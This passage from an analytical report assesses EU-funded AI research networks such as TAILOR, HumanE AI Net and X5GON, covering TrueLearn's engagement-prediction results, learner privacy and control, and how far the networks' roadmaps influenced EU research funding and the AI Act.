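The largest test used 248,643 log entries from 18,933 learners, who watched 3,884 lectures on computer science and data science between December 2016 and February 2018. The researchers tuned the models on 70% of the learners and tested them on the other 30%. The models used each learner's earlier behaviour to predict their response to a fragment. Recall is the share of actual engagements that the model predicted.

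| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume the person's last behaviour continues | 0.629 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.766 |
| One-skill model | 0.608 | 0.837 | 0.679 | 0.641 |
| TrueLearn with novelty | 0.603 | 0.835 | 0.677 | 0.649 |

The one-skill model adapts TrueSkill, a system for rating game players. It treats the learner and the whole video as opponents, each with a single skill level, and did as well as TrueLearn, which uses thousands of topics.

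TrueLearn's F1 was 0.052 higher than that of the simple rule that behaviour continues. The gain came from recall, because TrueLearn predicted engagement more often, but its accuracy was lower, at 0.649 against 0.766. Bulathwela and colleagues preferred F1 because most learners in the data were either mostly engaged or mostly disengaged, so a method could get high accuracy just by predicting the usual outcome. But F1 doesn't count correct predictions that someone will leave, and a recommendation system should also be good at making those.

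The simple rule is hard to beat because people who have watched one fragment of a lecture will probably watch the next. However, it is useless for choosing a new lecture because it makes the same prediction for every one. TrueLearn also had little data to learn from, with only about 13 log entries per learner, spread over many topics.

The researchers argued that TrueLearn does better as it gets more data about a person. For the most active users, they compared its F1 with that of the one-skill model over the first and last 100 events. TrueLearn scored slightly lower over the first 100 (0.853 against 0.855) and higher over the last 100 (0.796 against 0.783). Both scores fell over time, but TrueLearn's fell less. The comparison used the test portion of a group of 20 people, which would be about six people with a 70:30 split.

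The researchers also argued that people can interpret the model. TrueLearn estimates a person's knowledge of named Wikipedia topics, so a student can use it to decide which subject to revise, which isn't possible with a single skill level. This is a good reason to prefer TrueLearn when the scores are equal, provided that its estimates of knowledge are right. The researchers tested only how well it predicted viewing, not whether a person with a high estimate for a topic knew it.

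### What learners could see and control

X5GON began two years before the EU settled on its definition of trustworthy AI, but it shared some of the same concerns. Pérez-Ortiz, Novak and colleagues wanted learners to be able to examine and question what the system infers about them. They thought this would build trust and help students learn, since students who can see gaps in their knowledge can plan what to study next.

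The best test of this approach with users came from UCL. *Watch Less and Uncover More* (Pérez-Ortiz, Verma and colleagues, 2022) studied the Content Flow Bar, a tool in X5Learn that uses Wikifier to display the topics covered at each point in a video, so that people can go straight to the part they want. The 26 participants looked for clips about machine learning and climate change, with and without the tool. With it, they spent less time watching and explored more, and 82% agreed that it made clips easier to find. This is good evidence that topic labels give people more control over a search, but the study didn't measure learning.

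Showing learners the system's estimates of their knowledge is harder. *TrueLearn* (2023) presents a software library based on the model, with charts of these estimates, but warns that not everyone will understand the charts equally well. *A Toolbox for Modelling Engagement with Educational Videos* (2024) still lists user studies to improve the charts as future work. The original model also gave learners no way to say that a fragment was too easy or too difficult, although its developers suggested adding one.

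Privacy was another part of learner control. With people's permission, X5GON stored a random identifier in a cookie to follow their visits across sites. X5GON's *Privacy Policy* describes the data as anonymised, but the identifier linked each person's visits, which was necessary for personal recommendations. People who refused could still get recommendations based on the page they were viewing. Some users were probably children, given the arithmetic lessons on eUčbeniki, and CORDIS lists, among the project's deliverables, a report that was to cover consent for minors.

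The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes Wikifier, but the OECD doesn't vet the tools it lists, and the Wikifier entry has no examples of use.

### Later work and what still runs

The TrueLearn results are now several years old, and UCL has since developed the approach further. The original model treated every Wikipedia topic as separate, so it couldn't use a learner's knowledge of one topic to estimate their knowledge of related ones. *Semantic TrueLearn* (2021) added a knowledge graph, which maps how topics relate. X5GON and Humane AI both funded this work, but the Humane AI funding doesn't show that the Jožef Stefan Institute took part. *TrueReason* (2025) combines TrueLearn with a large language model. The learner talks to an assistant, which uses TrueLearn's estimates to recommend a video. The learner can then watch it, ask for a summary or request something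 else.

X5GON had trouble becoming a lasting service. In 2022, IRCAI listed it under UCL as an "early stage" project that needed funding, staff and customers. The partners had promised to maintain its website for at least five years after the project ended, which was until 2025. X5GON's *Discovery*, a page for the search service, was online in May 2026, but on a general hosting service rather than the project's own domain. This does not show that the search still works or that anyone uses it.

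The two older Slovenian services have lasted better. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *About the Wikifier* page was online in July 2026 and still directed visitors to a form for submitting documents. VideoLectures.NET was also online in mid-2026, and its *Events listed* page includes recordings from November 2025, among them one of a conference on science diplomacy in Ljubljana.

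## How far the networks shaped EU policy on trustworthy AI

The claim that the networks fed EU policy on trustworthy AI could mean any of four things, each harder to prove than the one before:

1. The networks used the EU's vocabulary.
2. They gave advice to policymakers.
3. A policy document adopted some of that advice.
4. The policy would have been different without it.

The networks clearly used the vocabulary of trustworthy AI and gave advice. There is some evidence that the EU adopted their advice in research funding, but very little that it did so in the AI Act, its main law on AI. It is hard to find a policy that would have been different without them.

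### Policy came first

In June 2018, the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to advise it. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, 17 months before HumanE AI Net and TAILOR began. The guidelines contain the EU's three-part definition of trustworthy AI and seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

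TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*, drafted by early 2022, explicitly builds on these guidelines. Its six dimensions of trustworthy AI, such as explainability and privacy, match six of the seven requirements fairly well. Human agency and oversight has no chapter of its own, although one recommendation concerns machines that can detect when they need human supervision and request it.

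The Commission had also used this vocabulary in its 2020 call for networks, reproduced in CORDIS's *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*. The call described "ethical and trustworthy" AI as the trademark of AI made in Europe, and its suggested topics included explainable AI, unbiased AI and human-centred interaction. With €12 million at stake, applicants had a financial reason to use these words, so their presence in a network's documents doesn't show whether the network influenced the Commission.

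Even the idea of writing roadmaps came from EU policymaking, since the Commission required each network to develop a common research agenda. The expert group had already recommended an EU roadmap for AI research in June 2019, according to Science|Business' *Commission-appointed panel publishes recommendations for artificial intelligence research* (2019).

Humane AI, the small preparatory project, is a partial exception. It started in early 2019, before the guidelines came out, but its research plan appeared seven months after them.

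### What the networks recommended

That plan, which Crowley (2019), in *HumanE AI Concept and Research Plan*, put together from a series of workshops, has five research challenges:

- learning and reasoning systems that people can guide while they work
- perception of people and their surroundings
- collaboration between people and AI
- the effects of AI on whole societies
- the legal and ethical basis of responsible AI

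Most of the plan is about science, but one passage calls for AI systems to be "under the Rule of Law", so that people can contest decisions that affect them and whoever puts a system on the market is liable for it. The plan also proposed small joint studies, so that researchers could take up new problems without waiting years for the next funding round. The next network, HumanE AI Net, adopted this idea as its microprojects, so the plan's clearest effect was on that network rather than on policy. No one from the Jožef Stefan Institute was among the plan's two authors and 14 other contributors.

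IRCAI describes Humane AI's roadmap as a set of recommendations to EU funding bodies on how to run large, long-term research initiatives. CORDIS also lists two project deliverables with input for Horizon Europe, which the Commission was still planning at the time.

TAILOR's roadmap covers 2022 to 2030. One of its stated purposes is to influence the Commission's future work programmes, which set out the topics that EU research funding will pay for. These are some of its main recommendations:

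| When | Recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| Short term | Develop ways to measure how trustworthy an AI system is |
| Short term | Develop standards and metrics for explainability, safety, robustness, fairness and accountability |
| Short term | Build benchmarks for software that automates the design of AI systems |
| Long term | Build tools that audit AI systems continuously and reduce any problems they find |
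| Long term | Enable autonomous systems to recognise questionable or unethical decisions and ask for human supervision |
| Long term | Design systems that people can verify against legal, social and technical criteria, especially for risky uses |

These are requests for research and tools, not for changes in the law. Some ideas from TAILOR's workshops with industry went further. Participants in a transport workshop suggested redefining some rules for certifying AI systems. They also discussed letting self-driving cars break traffic rules in an emergency, which would make the cars much harder to certify. At a healthcare workshop, experts discussed a binding legal framework for federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patients' data. Neither idea made the final list of recommendations. According to CORDIS, TAILOR held these workshops with HumanE AI Net,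 so they are one place where the two networks combined their advice.

The AI-on-Demand Platform's *Contribute to the Roadmap for Trustworthy AI 2020-2030* (2022) identifies Michela Milano of the University of Bologna and Marc Schoenauer of Inria, France's computer science research institute, as the roadmap's main authors. A questionnaire to the leaders of TAILOR's research areas drew too few contributions, so the editors turned to workshops, including one on the draft in February 2022 with more than 80 participants. The roadmap's account of the process credits the other TAILOR members only as a group. Someone from the institute in Ljubljana may have contributed, but this evidence isn't enough to credit the institute with authorship.

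TAILOR's other well-known product, the *Handbook on Trustworthy AI*, is an online encyclopaedia of terms, arranged by the same six dimensions. Francesca Pratesi of Italy's National Research Council explained on TAILOR's website, in a text that CORDIS quotes, that the aim was to create a common language. The handbook was meant mainly for researchers and students. Officials could look up terms in it, but it does not offer policy advice.

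In September 2023, six networks, including HumanE AI Net and TAILOR, published the first version of a joint research agenda, as announced in the AI-on-Demand Platform's *The Joint Strategic Research Agenda (SRA)* (2023). TAILOR and ELISE, a network focused on machine learning, led the work, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*. The 2024 version has nine research challenges and adds the priority of making foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) safe, reliable and compliant with regulation.

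### Adoption in research funding

A research roadmap is most likely to influence decisions about research funding. The networks' advice had a recognised route to the Commission through Adra, the AI, Data and Robotics Association. Adra represents companies and research organisations in a partnership with the Commission and publishes its own agenda, the SRIDA, with recommendations for Horizon Europe.

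The European Commission's *Networks of Excellence* page calls the joint agenda "a significant contribution" to Adra's roadmap. This is the best evidence of uptake because it comes from the funder. However, the page promotes a programme on which the Commission has spent over €100 million, and it doesn't identify any priority that came from the networks. It says only that the agenda "can serve" as a basis for Horizon Europe, not that it did.

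*Actionable recommendations and support for updating the SRIDA 2* (Linden, 2025) describes how Adra writes its agenda. Three editors, one each for AI, data and robotics, prepare a draft and collect comments at workshops, by email and in surveys. The Commission invited the networks to identify gaps in European AI research for this process. The account is useful, but it comes from people with a stake in the process. Linden works at Linköping University, TAILOR's coordinator, and the reviewers were Schoenauer and Fredrik Heintz, who led TAILOR.

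Heintz was also the lead editor of the agenda itself. Heintz, Belbachir and Curry (2023), in *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027*, recommended six priorities for EU funding:

- new technical foundations for AI, data and robotics
- trustworthy general-purpose AI
- shared frameworks for data and models
- a new generation of robots
- AI for science
- tools that help people comply with regulation

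The 18 listed contributors include Schoenauer, HumanE AI Net's coordinator Paul Lukowicz, and Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan Institute. Grobelnik's listing is the closest documented link between the AI Laboratory and advice on EU research policy. The list doesn't show which part of the agenda he worked on or whether HumanE AI Net was involved.

The Commission has certainly used Adra's agenda, the SRIDA. In a 2022 call for more networks, reproduced in CORDIS's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, it asked applicants to work on topics "prioritised in the latest SRIDA". The previous edition that Heintz and colleagues cite is from September 2020, when HumanE AI Net and TAILOR both began. If the Commission meant that edition, its priorities can't have come from the two networks' roadmaps. The older projects, AI4EU and Humane AI, are more likely sources.

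The networks probably had more influence as a model for later networks. In the 2022 call, the Commission required applicants to complement the networks it had already chosen. According to CORDIS, it had presented an earlier call, for a network on safe and secure AI, as a way to "complement and extend" the Horizon 2020 initiative. ELIAS, which both of the institute's AI departments joined, is among the newer networks. The Commission evidently liked the format, but it had devised that format itself.

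Specific ideas are difficult to trace, partly because the documents drew on one another. TAILOR's editors studied the AI4EU and Adra research agendas before writing their roadmap, and TAILOR's coordinator then edited Adra's next agenda. A priority that appears in all of them could have started anywhere. Showing that a network changed a funding decision would require finding a recommendation that appeared first in the network's advice and later in a call, and then ruling out other sources.

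Foundation models come close to being an example of the networks' influence on EU policy. TAILOR included a section on them in its first roadmap, explaining that they had gained momentum since the network wrote its proposal, and the Commission later revised its planned calls to take account of generative AI. But in its reply to a critical audit, the European Commission (2024) attributes the change to the "new wave of generative AI". After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, officials had little need for a research network to point out the subject's importance.

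It is also unclear whether the networks influenced EU policy on AI for science. Adra made the field a priority in 2023, the networks' 2024 agenda included using AI to speed up research, and the Commission published a European strategy for AI in science in October 2025. The networks may have influenced the strategy, but they and the Commission may also have been responding separately to AI's successes in biology.

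The networks' roadmaps came too late to shape the 2021 Coordinated Plan on AI, which the Commission drew up with member states. The plan came out in April 2021, seven months after HumanE AI Net and TAILOR began and ten months before the public workshop on TAILOR's roadmap. Its main aims were to speed up investment, put national strategies into practice and align them.

### The AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in the same month as the Coordinated Plan. TAILOR's roadmap discusses the proposal, so the roadmap cannot have influenced the original draft. It could have influenced the changes Parliament and the member states made before adopting the law in 2024.

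The expert group's influence is much easier to show. In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, the Commission derived the requirements for high-risk AI systems from the group's guidelines. The introductory paragraphs that explain the final Act's purpose, called recitals, also refer to the guidelines and describe the seven principles.

One recital also mentions AI4EU's AI-on-demand platform as a service that should help companies and inspection bodies apply the Act. That role doesn't mean AI4EU's researchers influenced what the Act requires.

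In its first 18 months, HumanE AI Net held an online panel on AI regulation with Eva Kaili, then a member of the European Parliament. The panel was part of a series that attracted well over 1,000 participants in total, according to CORDIS. The CORDIS account doesn't mention any proposal that Kaili took back to Parliament. Her attendance shows only that the researchers had a chance to make their case. An amendment that followed a point made at the panel would be good evidence of influence.

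Technical standards are a more promising route. The Act sets broad requirements, such as an appropriate level of robustness, and European standards bodies work out what they mean in practice. *The road to future AI is paved with trust*, an article from KInIT, a Slovak research institute in TAILOR, presents the roadmap as a first step towards standardisation. Heintz similarly told Linköping University (2022) that legislation and standards must be based on knowledge, which researchers can supply. These are hopes for the future, and KInIT doesn't name a standard that used the roadmap. Still, a standard for fairness or robustness needs measurable criteria, which TAILOR recommended that researchers develop.

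The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The requirements closest to TAILOR's research, on robustness, transparency and human oversight of high-risk systems, therefore don't yet apply to most of the companies concerned. Research could still affect how companies meet these requirements, even if it had little effect on the wording.

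### Researchers as advisers

Some network leaders had already helped make EU policy. Heintz was a member of the High-Level Expert Group, and Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork was its vice-chair. O'Sullivan also contributed to Humane AI's research plan and signed the 2020 edition of Adra's agenda, as Insight Centre's *Barry O’Sullivan and Ed Curry sign agenda for ‘digital transformation of Europe’* (2020) reported.

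This is a plausible route for influence, since an expert who helps to draft guidelines has far more say than one who submits a roadmap. But the group did its main work before HumanE AI Net and TAILOR existed, so that work can't be credited to the networks. The networks' documents may also resemble EU policy simply because some of the same people worked on both.

Grobelnik has the best-documented advisory role of anyone at the AI Laboratory. The laboratory's website, Ailab, describes him as Slovenia's Digital Champion at the European Commission. Member states appoint Digital Champions as national ambassadors for digital skills and technology. The position gave him access to EU officials, but it came from Slovenia rather than a research network, and the website doesn't connect it with the AI Act. He has also served as an AI expert for the OECD, whose recommendations are separate from EU law.

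Authorship is clearer for the Department of Knowledge Technologies, where Sašo Džeroski co-wrote ELIAS's research agenda in *ELIAS Pathways to Responsible and Sustainable AI* (Sebe, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, 2025). The agenda appeared in October 2025, more than a year after the EU adopted the AI Act, so it can only affect later decisions. Džeroski's contribution also doesn't count towards the AI Laboratory's record, even though the laboratory belongs to ELIAS too.

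### X5GON and UNESCO

X5GON's policy work concerned open education. According to CORDIS, the project promoted UNESCO's recommendation on open educational resources, which its member states adopted in November 2019, and supported a coalition working to put it into practice. UNESCO is a United Nations agency, and its recommendations don't bind governments as an EU regulation does.

Slovenia was closely involved with the recommendation from the start. Its government and UNESCO held a world congress on open educational resources in Ljubljana in September 2017, the month X5GON began, so the campaign for the recommendation was under way before the project had any results. X5GON could supply a working example of what the recommendation's supporters wanted. That could help promote the recommendation, but it does not show that the project shaped its text. The recommendation was also not EU policy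 on trustworthy AI.

### Outside assessments

The Global Partnership on AI, an international body set up by governments to support responsible AI, shortlisted HumanE AI Net among 30 promising initiatives. Several of the network's researchers were also experts for the partnership, so the selection was not entirely independent.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, was much less positive about the wider programme in a May 2024 report. It concluded that the EU had so far had little success in developing a European AI ecosystem. The Commission's coordination with member states had "limited effects", and its research spending had not significantly raised private investment. The auditors also found that the AI-on-demand platform had started slowly and that the Commission needed to do more to make sure people used the results of EU-funded research. Science|Business'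 *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) attributed a €600 million shortfall in AI spending to Horizon Europe's late start.

The audit covered investment and coordination, but not the AI Act. It is therefore a fair criticism of the system the networks belonged to, but not a judgement on HumanE AI Net, TAILOR or their advice. The auditors' complaint about unused results is still relevant to the networks, because it applies to roadmaps as much as to software.

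In its reply, the Commission argued that an ecosystem takes time to build, and pointed out that the platform offered more than 193,000 "AI assets" and that Adra had grown to over 133 members in less than three years. These figures don't measure whether anyone used the assets or acted on the association's advice. The Commission also promised to collect information on what Horizon Europe projects do with their results after the projects end. This won't cover HumanE AI Net and TAILOR, which were Horizon 2020 projects.
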